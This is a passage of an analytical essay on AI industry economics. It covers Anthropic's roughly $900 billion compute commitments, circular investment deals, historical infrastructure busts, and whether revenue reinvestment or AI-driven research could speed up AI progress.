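But Amazon still has to build the data centres and supply the power. If that costs it $15 billion, it has in effect given Anthropic $15 billion of equipment and electricity in exchange for shares. Anthropic can train a model on those chips just as well as on chips paid for by a pension fund. So circular deals help to pay for scale-ups, but they are poor evidence of demand, because a supplier can increase its own sales by giving its customer the money to buy.

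Amazon's investment in the deal covers at most a quarter of what Anthropic promised to spend, so at least $75 billion has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

A better test is whether a company could pay its suppliers without their investments, and the two companies differ on it. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's business brought in more cash than it used, so customers were paying the compute bills and most of the investors' money was still in the bank. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was smaller than its payments to Microsoft alone, so some of those payments must have come from its investors' money, and Microsoft is one of those investors. The objection was therefore strong for OpenAI in 2025 but is much weaker for Anthropic in 2026.

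Circular deals also expose both sides to the same risk. If demand for AI fell, Amazon would sell less to Anthropic, one of its largest cloud customers, and its Anthropic shares would lose value at the same time. Amazon would then be less willing to invest again just when Anthropic needed the money.

Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from a small group of heavy spenders, most of them backed by venture capital, so part of what they spend on AI is investors' money. A slump in venture capital would therefore reduce Anthropic's revenue while making new funding harder to find, even though that revenue may come from thousands of independent firms.

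## What happens when compute is bought before the demand is known?

AI companies order data centres one to two years before they open, so the size of an order depends on a guess about how much customers will be spending by then. If the guess is too low, the company turns customers away or pays a high price for compute at short notice. If it is too high, the company owes money for chips that no customer is paying to use.

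### Amodei's trillion-dollar order

At the start of 2026 Anthropic's run rate was about $10 billion, after three years of roughly tenfold annual growth. In his February interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei extended that trend to $100 billion in December 2026 and $1 trillion in December 2027. On that forecast, Anthropic could have ordered compute costing $1 trillion a year from late 2027, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue then came to $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold growth, or tenfold growth that arrived a year late, would have the same result.

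If a company plans for revenue to grow by a factor of *G* each year and it grows by a factor of *g* instead, its revenue after *t* years is (*g*/*G*)^*t* of the plan. Fivefold growth for two years would have given Anthropic $250 billion in revenue, a quarter of what it planned for. A year's delay would have left it with $100 billion, a tenth of the plan.

The $800 billion case is harsher than a real order would be, because the compute bill equals all of the expected revenue. The steady-state company that Amodei described in the same interview earns $1.50 for each dollar it spends on compute. It would spend $667 billion to support $1 trillion of revenue, so it could lose a third of its expected sales before revenue fell below the compute bill, ignoring other costs. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, notes that Amodei also counts on business customers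 being less fickle than consumers.

A margin of that size does little against a delay when planned growth is fast.

| Planned yearly growth | Revenue if growth comes a year late, as a share of the plan | Enough to cover the compute bill? |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10% | No |
| 3-fold | 33% | No |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | Just |
| 1.2-fold | 83% | Yes |

### How much should a cautious company buy?

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a dollar of compute can serve $3 of sales. Each dollar of unused compute loses $1, and each dollar of compute the company is short gives up $2 of profit. The company makes the most money on average if it buys enough to meet demand in 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, of the possible outcomes.

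Anthropic plans much more cautiously than the newsvendor calculation suggests. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some extra caution is justified because the newsvendor calculation treats every lost dollar alike, but a company that goes bankrupt also loses all its later profits.

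Amodei told Patel that Anthropic would not order enough compute to cover a full tenfold rise in revenue in 2026, but its revenue run rate then rose ninefold in ten months. The company covered the shortfall with $5.0 billion of expensive short-notice compute, which contributed to its third-quarter loss. Ordering too little cost about $1.7 billion that quarter if long contracts would have been a third cheaper, as the previous section assumed, but ordering too much could have cost many times more.

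The loss also complicates Amodei's argument that AI companies make profits when they underestimate demand and losses when they overestimate it, because they choose their compute in advance. Anthropic underestimated demand and made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, as Rijo reports, but it made a loss in the third. A company that can rent more chips at short notice can relieve a shortage and give up the profit that comes with it.

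Patel thought Anthropic was too cautious for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to match a "country of geniuses" within a few years. He argued that if customers were slow to buy, the AIs could do AI research or start companies, and a rival that had ordered a trillion dollars of compute would have more of them. Amodei agreed that the rival would gain something, but said it might go bankrupt before benefiting if such AI arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027.

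The industry as a whole is betting on much more growth than Anthropic is. Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. He also estimated that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Generative AI sales were approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026 and would have to more than double every year to cover even the lower figure, although some of the chips will be used for other work.

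A company with spare chips can sometimes rent them out, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google. This partly protects the company if it has overestimated its own demand. It fails when the whole industry has overestimated demand, because everyone then has spare chips.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months to September 2027. EconoTimes reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

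Some of Anthropic's commitments are firmer than others. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion on take-or-pay terms, whether or not it uses the capacity. But it pays only as the capacity is delivered, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, so a delayed data centre also delays payment. About $213.8 billion of the total comes from agreements that include a right to terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic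 Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has committed to pay for compute. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At the end of June, customers had contracted to spend only about $10.8 billion, which is 15% of the compute payments due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which reduces the mismatch but also its margin.

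So far few customers seem to have used their freedom to leave. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much. But eight ninths of that spending is less than a year old, so nobody knows how these customers would behave in a recession. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that some companies were already reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models.

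After its other cash costs, Anthropic could have spent at most about 73% of its third-quarter revenue on compute without drawing down its cash. Dividing the compute payments by 0.73 gives the revenue needed to cover them.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year | Revenue needed per year | Compared with the $81 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion | $97 billion | 1.2 times |
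| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $161 billion | 2.0 times |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | $41 billion | 0.5 times |

The averages don't show any rise or fall within a period, and Anthropic will surely sign more contracts. Still, the existing contracts require its revenue to double, which would take about seven months if revenue tripled every year and a little under four years if it grew 20% a year.

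If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $81 billion and it ordered no more compute, it could pay about $59 billion a year from sales and would be short by about $200 billion in total by the end of 2030. The roughly $213 billion in cash it has after its stock-market listing would just cover that. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the cash would run out in 2029, though by then Anthropic would probably have cancelled what it could. Both cases assume that other costs shrink in proportion to revenue, which is optimistic if revenue falls because prices do.

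Anthropic's commitments are therefore much smaller, relative to its revenue, than the order in Amodei's example. That order, $1 trillion a year, would have been 100 times Anthropic's revenue when he gave the interview. The company's commitments for late 2027 to 2030 average about 1.4 times its October run rate.

### Do larger projects take longer to pay back?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute would soon slow because bigger projects have longer lead times. It measured lead time from the planning of a new model to its release.

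| Main constraint | Size of investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

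On these estimates, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. Epoch AI also expects investors to proceed in tenfold steps rather than all at once. Suppose they are considering $1 trillion of data centres, but demand turns out to support only $100 billion. Building everything at once would waste $900 billion, so they could build $100 billion first and see how much demand there is before spending the rest. But they would have to wait for that first stage to open and for customers to respond, and the wait gets longer with each step.

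Longer lead times also make forecasts worse. If a company plans for revenue to triple each year and it only doubles, revenue is 44% of the plan after two years and 20% after four.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's stock of compute at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Epoch AI says each tenfold increase in scale may add as little as four months to lead times. It also notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days and that companies can apply for permits before they have funding. The delay applies to a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the company gave them a larger share.

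The slowdown had not appeared by 2026. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025 and was expected to more than double in 2026, while Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year.

Anthropic also avoided the lead time by renting capacity in May in the Colossus data centres, which SpaceX had already built. The capacity began arriving that month. SpaceX had taken the risk of building before it knew how much demand there would be. Renting costs more, and it works only while another company has spare capacity.

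Anthropic's newer contracts fit Epoch AI's estimates better. Cape Fear Advisors lists a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, recorded in July 2026, for delivery across 2027 and 2028. In April Anthropic agreed with Google and Broadcom on about 3.5 gigawatts, to be supplied from 2027 to 2031, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Peterson (2026) adds up Anthropic's known deals and expects its capacity to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. That is about 1.7-fold growth a year for five years, well below the recent rate. New contracts will raise that figure, but those that need new power stations or chip factories must be signed soon to add much before 2030.

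There is less evidence that investors are waiting for returns. Termination rights and conditions in some of Anthropic's contracts let it build in steps. But in February, Amazon planned to invest $200 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, long before generative AI sales could have paid for it. All three later raised their plans. Companies with large profits from other businesses can afford to build the next stage before they know how the last one did.

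### Railways and optical fibre

Investors have overbuilt infrastructure for a useful new technology before. In 1846, at the height of Britain's railway mania, Parliament passed more than 260 acts for new railways, covering about 9,500 miles. Companies never built roughly a third of that. Investors usually paid a small deposit for their shares and owed the rest when it was needed for construction, so, like Anthropic, they committed to later payments before they knew how much demand there would be.

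Britain's railways grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to about 6,100 in 1850. Passenger journeys roughly doubled over the same period, to about 70 million, so there were fewer journeys per mile of track. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value. *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that traffic figures available at the time were enough to show that revenue would disappoint investors.

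American telecoms companies made a similar mistake with optical fibre in the late 1990s. Executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is about 12.5-fold growth a year. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then researchers at AT&T, found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. A network built for two years of growth at the claimed rate would have had room for about 157 times the original traffic. At the actual rate, traffic would have taken more than seven years to fill it.

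About 3% of the installed fibre was in use in 2002, by one widely quoted estimate. Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, went bankrupt that January with about $22 billion of assets on its books. The Singaporean company ST Telemedia later bought a majority of it for $250 million. Internet traffic kept growing, and a buyer who had paid so little needed far less revenue to make a profit on the same cables.

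Fast growth in use did not protect the original investors, because they had borrowed or paid on the assumption that revenue would come sooner. A company that borrows $1 billion at 10% interest owes about $1.6 billion after five years with no revenue. Networks with spare capacity also cut prices to compete, so the traffic that did arrive brought in less than the investors had expected.

### Chips lose value faster

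AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas railway track and optical fibre last for decades and can still serve customers who arrive late. If new chips give 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, a five-year-old chip is worth about 19% of its original price, even if it still works.

Suppose a company opens a $50 billion data centre, including $40 billion of equipment, and its customers arrive five years late. By then the equipment would be worth about $7 billion, and the buildings and power connections might still be worth their original $10 billion. The company would have lost about two thirds of its investment before earning anything. A shortage can delay the loss, as it did in 2026 when rents for existing chips rose, but a glut would speed it up.

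One advantage of chips' short life is that a glut should end sooner than it did with fibre, because surplus chips would be too old to matter much by the time they were competing with new ones, while unused fibre could still compete with new cables years later. Companies can also use spare chips for research, so an overbuild might produce better models for a year or two, at investors' expense, before money for later models ran short.

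Some of the losses would fall on suppliers and lenders. Cape Fear Advisors describes a financing company that bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could owe much of that money just as its chip sales were falling.

### A model of booms and busts

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, use a mathematical model to ask when a growing technology market becomes unstable. (An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI collapses, as it did in the 1980s.) For a single product, the model follows supply *x*, unmet demand *y* and investment *z*:

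*x*′ = *bz* − *dx*

*y*′ = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy*

*z*′ = *αxy* − *cz*

The prime means the rate of change. Investment creates supply at rate *b*, and supply decays at rate *d*. Demand grows back at rate *r* towards the market size *u*, and falls when buyers find the product they want. Each sale also attracts more investment, which fades at rate *c*. The parameter *α* controls both how quickly sales satisfy demand and how strongly they attract investment.

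When *α* is high, sales attract a lot of investment, and the resulting supply keeps arriving after buyers have what they want. Demand falls, so investment dries up and supply shrinks until demand recovers and the cycle starts again. With the paper's parameters, supply never takes off if *α* is below 0.001. The market stabilizes if *α* is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and above that it booms and busts indefinitely, without any outside shock.

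Roman and Bertolotti then connect ten technologies, each linked to five others on average. A technology's market size *u* now grows when demand for its neighbours is higher than its own, at a rate set by the diffusion parameter *σ*. With *α* at 0.001, the market settles down when *σ* is 0.001, but when *σ* is 0.005, the booms and busts become irregular and tend to get larger until demand collapses to zero. The growing market restores demand quickly after each bust, which attracts another rush of investment. The timing is practically unpredictable, because two runs whose starting demand differs by 0.01 soon follow different paths. Networks dominated by a few highly connected technologies become unstable at lower values of *α* and *σ*.

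The model gives a plausible reason why a market can grow over the long run and still ruin its investors, but it is weak evidence about AI. Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and did not fit them to data. They mainly compare the model with 6.1 million sales of NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people traded heavily in 2021, and the comparison relies on the curves looking similar. NFT buyers also often hoped to resell at a higher price, whereas most businesses buy AI to use it.

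In the model, "diffusion" is the way progress in one technology enlarges the market for related ones, not adoption by customers, so the result does not show that faster adoption causes busts. Faster adoption would reduce the risk in Amodei's example, because revenue would arrive sooner after the spending.

The model also has no prices, debts or long-term contracts, which caused much of the damage in the railway and fibre busts. In the model, a customer's demand disappears after a purchase and returns later, while AI customers pay every month and have mostly increased their use. Its investment adds supply but never improves the product, so it leaves out the part of the reinvestment loop that could create new demand for the extra compute.

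## Could revenue-funded scaling accelerate on its own?

Roman and Bertolotti do not model how investment leads to a better product. This step is central to the models that forecasters and economists use to study takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up because AI itself, or the money it earns, drives further progress. The main accounts differ on who supplies the investment and how long customers take to pay.

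### Four accounts of takeoff

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI on human feedback, expects AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth turns explosive, so automating everything else would look like the continuation of a trend. In his forecast, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. The opposing view, usually called fast takeoff, is that AI may earn fairly little until shortly before it can do almost any job.

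In 2023 Christiano argued that revenue could help decide between the fast-takeoff view and his own. Suppose that, under the fast-takeoff view, yearly AI revenue just before takeoff is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten from $10 million to $10 trillion. When AI revenue reached $1 billion without a takeoff, that ruled out a third of the range and favored his view by a factor of 1.5. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $131 billion, which rules out 69% of the range and raises the factor to about three.

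A critic replied that fast takeoff implies nothing about how much weaker AI will earn. The critic argued that the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, so nobody should have been surprised that AI could earn $1 billion. This is a fair objection to the early part of the calculation, but it gets weaker as revenue grows. Anyone who expects revenue from weaker AI to level off has to say roughly where, and revenue has already passed several plausible limits.

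In Christiano's account, investment grows along with revenue, so adoption has to keep pace with model improvement. If models went from useful to superhuman in two years but large firms took three to approve a purchase, most of the trillions in revenue would arrive after takeoff. Slow adoption therefore raises the chance of a takeoff that is sudden by his own definition.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If it grew fivefold a year, closing the gap would take 5.7 years, and if it grew a hundredfold a year, two years. He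 put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 25%, and shorter than three years at about 50%.

Investors in this model respond to what AI could earn. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, when the world was spending perhaps $100 billion a year on chip research and $20 billion on AI software research. The prospect of such gains would justify far more spending before customers had paid for anything. Davidson treated adoption delay separately. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually being used for 20% to being used for over 95%.

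*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of the world economy, includes the whole feedback loop. Investment in chips, chip factories and research raises effective compute, which automates more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of everything people consume over time.

The planner can spend output from any part of the economy, so it does not need last year's AI sales to pay for next year's chips. *GATE* therefore estimates how fast scaling would be worthwhile, not how fast a company could scale on its sales. Epoch AI lists the absence of prices and competing companies among *GATE*'s limitations. The delays in the simulation come mostly from supply, because adding compute quickly costs disproportionately more than adding it slowly. Users can also switch on uncertainty about how much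 compute each task needs. The planner then learns this only as larger models arrive, which tends to postpone investment. The simulation does not include a separate delay for customers to approve a purchase and reorganise their work.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a more general theory in which several technologies help to improve one another and the economy pays for their improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theory and sets out the condition for acceleration. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises 1%. If 1% better algorithms make a model 0.8% more capable, and a 1% more capable model speeds up research by 0.5%, the strength of that loop is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The strengths of separate loops add together, and progress accelerates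 without any growth in outside inputs if the total is above one.

The condition depends on how strong the loops are, not on how long they take. In this theory, slow adoption could delay explosive growth without preventing it, unless the delay also weakened one of the links. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the loops' strength can change. A shortage of data, chips or skilled people can weaken a loop, so progress might accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

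### A test for the revenue loop

A simpler version of this condition can be checked against the revenue figures. Let *E* be effective compute, and let revenue *R* rise as a power of it:

*R* = *c* × *E*^*b*,

where *c* is a constant. If *b* is 0.5, quadrupling effective compute doubles revenue. Suppose also that companies spend a constant share of revenue on compute, which is the self-funding rule applied to the whole industry. Effective compute then grows for two reasons. Spending rises with revenue, and outside progress, such as cheaper chips, makes each dollar go further. Counting growth in doublings per year,

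growth of *E* = *b* × (growth of *E*) + outside progress,

and solving for the growth of *E* gives

growth of *E* = outside progress / (1 − *b*).

The fraction 1/(1 − *b*) is the sum of the series 1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … The first term is the outside progress, the second is the compute bought with the revenue from that progress, and the third is the compute bought with the revenue from the second term's compute. Each term arrives one pass later than the one before.

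| *b* | Multiplier on outside progress | Yearly growth of *E* if outside progress alone would double it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.2-fold |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.7-fold |
| 0.8 | 5 | 32-fold |
| 1 or more | No finite value | Rises with every pass until a ceiling binds |

If the ratio between the effects of successive rounds of reinvestment is below one, the loop makes growth faster but steady. If the ratio is one or above, the effects no longer shrink from round to round, and growth speeds up until customers, chips or the size of the economy stop it.

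Adoption delay sets the length of each pass. If *b* is 0.4, the multiplier reaches 1.56 after two passes, close to its eventual 1.67, so longer delays only postpone a limited gain. If *b* is above one, the delay determines how quickly growth accelerates. For example, if *b* is 1.14, compute triples each year and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, one pass raises the growth of compute to 4.9-fold a year and a second raises it to 8.6-fold. Those two passes take two years if each lasts one year, but 6 to 14 years if each lasts three to seven years, the range given by adding two years of construction to Amodei's estimates of adoption time.

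### What recent growth implies

Suppose revenue grows 3.5-fold a year, which is between the tripling of 2024 and the faster growth of 2025, while the leading companies' compute grows threefold. If compute is the only input, then

*b* = ln 3.5 / ln 3 = 1.14,

which is just above the threshold. But algorithms improved over the same period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Effective compute would then have grown 18-fold, and

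*b* = ln 3.5 / ln 18 = 0.43,

which is well below the threshold. Other estimates of software progress fall in between. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

| Software progress counted | Yearly growth of effective compute | *b* | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 1.14 | Accelerates |
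| 2.5-fold | 7.6-fold | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 6-fold | 18-fold | 0.43 | 1.8 |

The threefold row matches three published estimates that the compute required halves every six to eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that their agreement is a coincidence. Two of them concern the compute needed to train a model and are misleading for different reasons. The third concerns the compute needed to run a model, which fell mostly because companies trained small models to copy large ones.

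Ordinary adoption confounds the estimate in every row. Some of the 3.5-fold growth in revenue came from customers who would have started paying for AI, or found more uses for it, even if models had stopped improving. The share of American firms using AI rose 1.4-fold in about a year. If that whole rise would have happened anyway, and each new adopter spent as much as the old ones, better models account for only a 2.5-fold rise in revenue. The compute-only estimate of *b* in the first row then falls from 1.14 to 0.83, which is below the threshold. The estimate in the last row falls from 0.43 to 0.32.

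Diffusion can also hide the effect of better models. Customers take years to use what a new model can do, so part of the revenue from today's compute hasn't arrived. If compute had always grown at the same rate, the delay would not matter, because each year's revenue would reflect equally fast growth some years earlier. But if compute growth has recently sped up, revenue is still catching up and the calculation underestimates *b*. To separate the two effects, a company would have to keep its models fixed for a year or two and watch revenue, which no company wants to do.

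The loop's other assumption, that spending follows revenue, also fits the record badly so far. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew more than fortyfold and its compute bill about elevenfold. Its sales first had to catch up with spending that investors had been covering, and the loop is weaker during that catch-up. The leading companies' compute has kept growing about threefold a year, whereas a loop with *b* at 1.14 and no other limits should have raised that rate to nearly fivefold. A chip shortage or a low *b* could explain the gap equally well.

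### Does money buy better algorithms?

The two extreme estimates of *b* use the same data but differ in whether they count algorithmic progress as part of the loop. The estimate of 0.43 assumes that all of this progress would have happened whatever companies earned. The estimate of 1.14 leaves it out of the growth of compute and so attributes its whole effect on revenue to compute, as if companies got better algorithms only because they had more chips.

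The truth could be anywhere between. Let *f* be the share of algorithmic progress, counted in doublings, that happens because companies have more compute. A sixfold gain contains 1.63 times as many doublings as a threefold gain, so the strength of the loop is

0.43 × (1 + 1.63 × *f*).

This gives 0.43 when *f* is zero and 1.14 when *f* is one, and the loop reaches the threshold when *f* is about 0.8. Before any correction for diffusion, revenue-funded scaling therefore accelerates on its own only if at least about four fifths of algorithmic progress depends on buying more compute.

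Many algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for a model design called mixture of experts, which might make training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that never scaled up would miss most of that benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports a 2025 paper's thesis that a handful of such algorithms produced the vast majority of apparent progress in the efficiency of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

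Davidson thinks the effect on companies' own measurements is small. He guesses that they measure progress every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time. Outside estimates that compare models trained years apart would include much more of the effect, so the sixfold figure may contain gains that came from scale.

Money can also buy data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was tiny by industry standards and used ten fairly easy tests. If the result holds at larger scales, companies can buy much of what people call algorithmic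 progress by reinvesting their revenue.

The strongest evidence the other way comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Estimates of how fast leading training runs are growing rely on such figures and may also be too high.

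If a company can build a much better model without a much larger training run, revenue has less effect on how fast capability improves, whether sales are strong or weak. A year of disappointing sales need not delay the next model by a year. A rival with less revenue but good ideas can also keep up, and that competition pushes prices down.

Algorithmic gains do not remove the link, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic gave almost three quarters of its compute to research in the first half of 2026, so a company can keep its final training runs modest and still need an enormous compute budget. The value of *f* depends on how much of its algorithmic progress Anthropic would have made with half as many chips, which Kaplan's figures do not show. Two of the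 items that Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish would help to answer this: the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each company, and how each company divides its research budget between people, data and compute.

### How soon would the economy cap the loop?

Even a loop above the threshold must eventually slow to the economy's pace, because spending on compute comes out of the economy. Amodei expects the economy to grow at most 10% to 20% a year.

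Investment in AI data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and the world economy is about $110 trillion. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, tripling compute annually requires spending to grow about 2.1-fold a year. By a rough calculation, AI investment would reach a fifth of world output, taken here as the limit, in 4.2 years if the economy grows 3% a year and in 5.3 years if it grows 20% a year. Growth of 20% would be far beyond anything a large country has sustained, but it would delay the limit by only about a year. Physical limits on chip supply may slow the companies sooner.

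Growth after spending reaches its ceiling again depends on algorithms. Suppose spending on compute can then grow only 20% a year and chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year, so that physical compute grows 1.7-fold a year. If algorithms still improve sixfold a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year, compared with 18-fold before. If four fifths of algorithmic progress depends on compute, algorithms improve only about 2.8-fold a year, and effective compute grows less than fivefold. This dependence would push the revenue loop over the threshold, but it would also make the slowdown at the ceiling much sharper.

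Defenders of takeoff do not accept Amodei's 10% to 20% as fixed. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, automation raises output and higher output pays for more automation, so economic growth is a result of the model and can rise far above historical rates. If AI could do nearly all work, the number of workers would grow as fast as companies could build chips to run them, and the old limits on growth would no longer hold. But the argument needs AI to do nearly everything, because any essential tasks that people still have to do hold back the rest. *GATE* includes this effect, along with limits on energy and on how much heat computing can give off.

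The other objection is that obstacles to adoption, such as approvals, liability and the redesign of work, lengthen each pass through the loop. This objection is weaker if the loop is below the threshold, because delay does not change the eventual growth rate. It is strong for a loop slightly above the threshold, since seven-year passes would spread the first two rounds of acceleration over more than a decade, and the companies would probably have reached the limit on spending by then.

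Companies may also choose not to spend their revenue on larger models. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each limit only after they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Under such an agreement, revenue could keep rising while the size and quality of the models stayed level. Some of the money would then go to serving customers, who would have more time to make use of what the models can already do.

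### Research that needs no customers

The main reply to the objections about customers and adoption is the algorithmic loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI. A developer can use AI to design better training methods without waiting for customers to approve it. If this loop were strong enough, AI could improve very fast while most firms were still deciding whether to buy older models.

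Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Progress would keep accelerating on its own, with no growth in people or chips, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI tools speed up engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. That is below the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues add that the figure has been rising and that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

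Models already do well on research tasks with a known answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time on a test of reproducing research results in 2024, and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the testing organisation METR, also find that the skills used in AI research are improving fast and that this progress is getting harder to measure. Reproducing a result shows whether a model can carry out a plan, but not whether it can invent new methods, which the algorithmic loop depends on most.

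Evidence from inside a company is harder to interpret. METR estimated that research at Anthropic had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

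Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Researchers produce ideas and code, and chips test them, so a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

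If AI doubles the work that researchers do and compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If compute doubles as well, progress becomes twice as fast. Quadrupling research compute alone, which is about what a year of Anthropic's recent growth in compute spending would buy, makes progress 1.9 times as fast. After accounting for the added compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

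AI research can advance without customers using its results, but someone has to pay for the experiments, and at Anthropic customers now cover most of that cost. Adoption speed therefore affects how fast AI can improve AI, though less directly than it affects the size of the next data centre. This dependence is weaker for a company that can move existing chips from serving customers to research, which would speed up progress for a while but reduce its sales.

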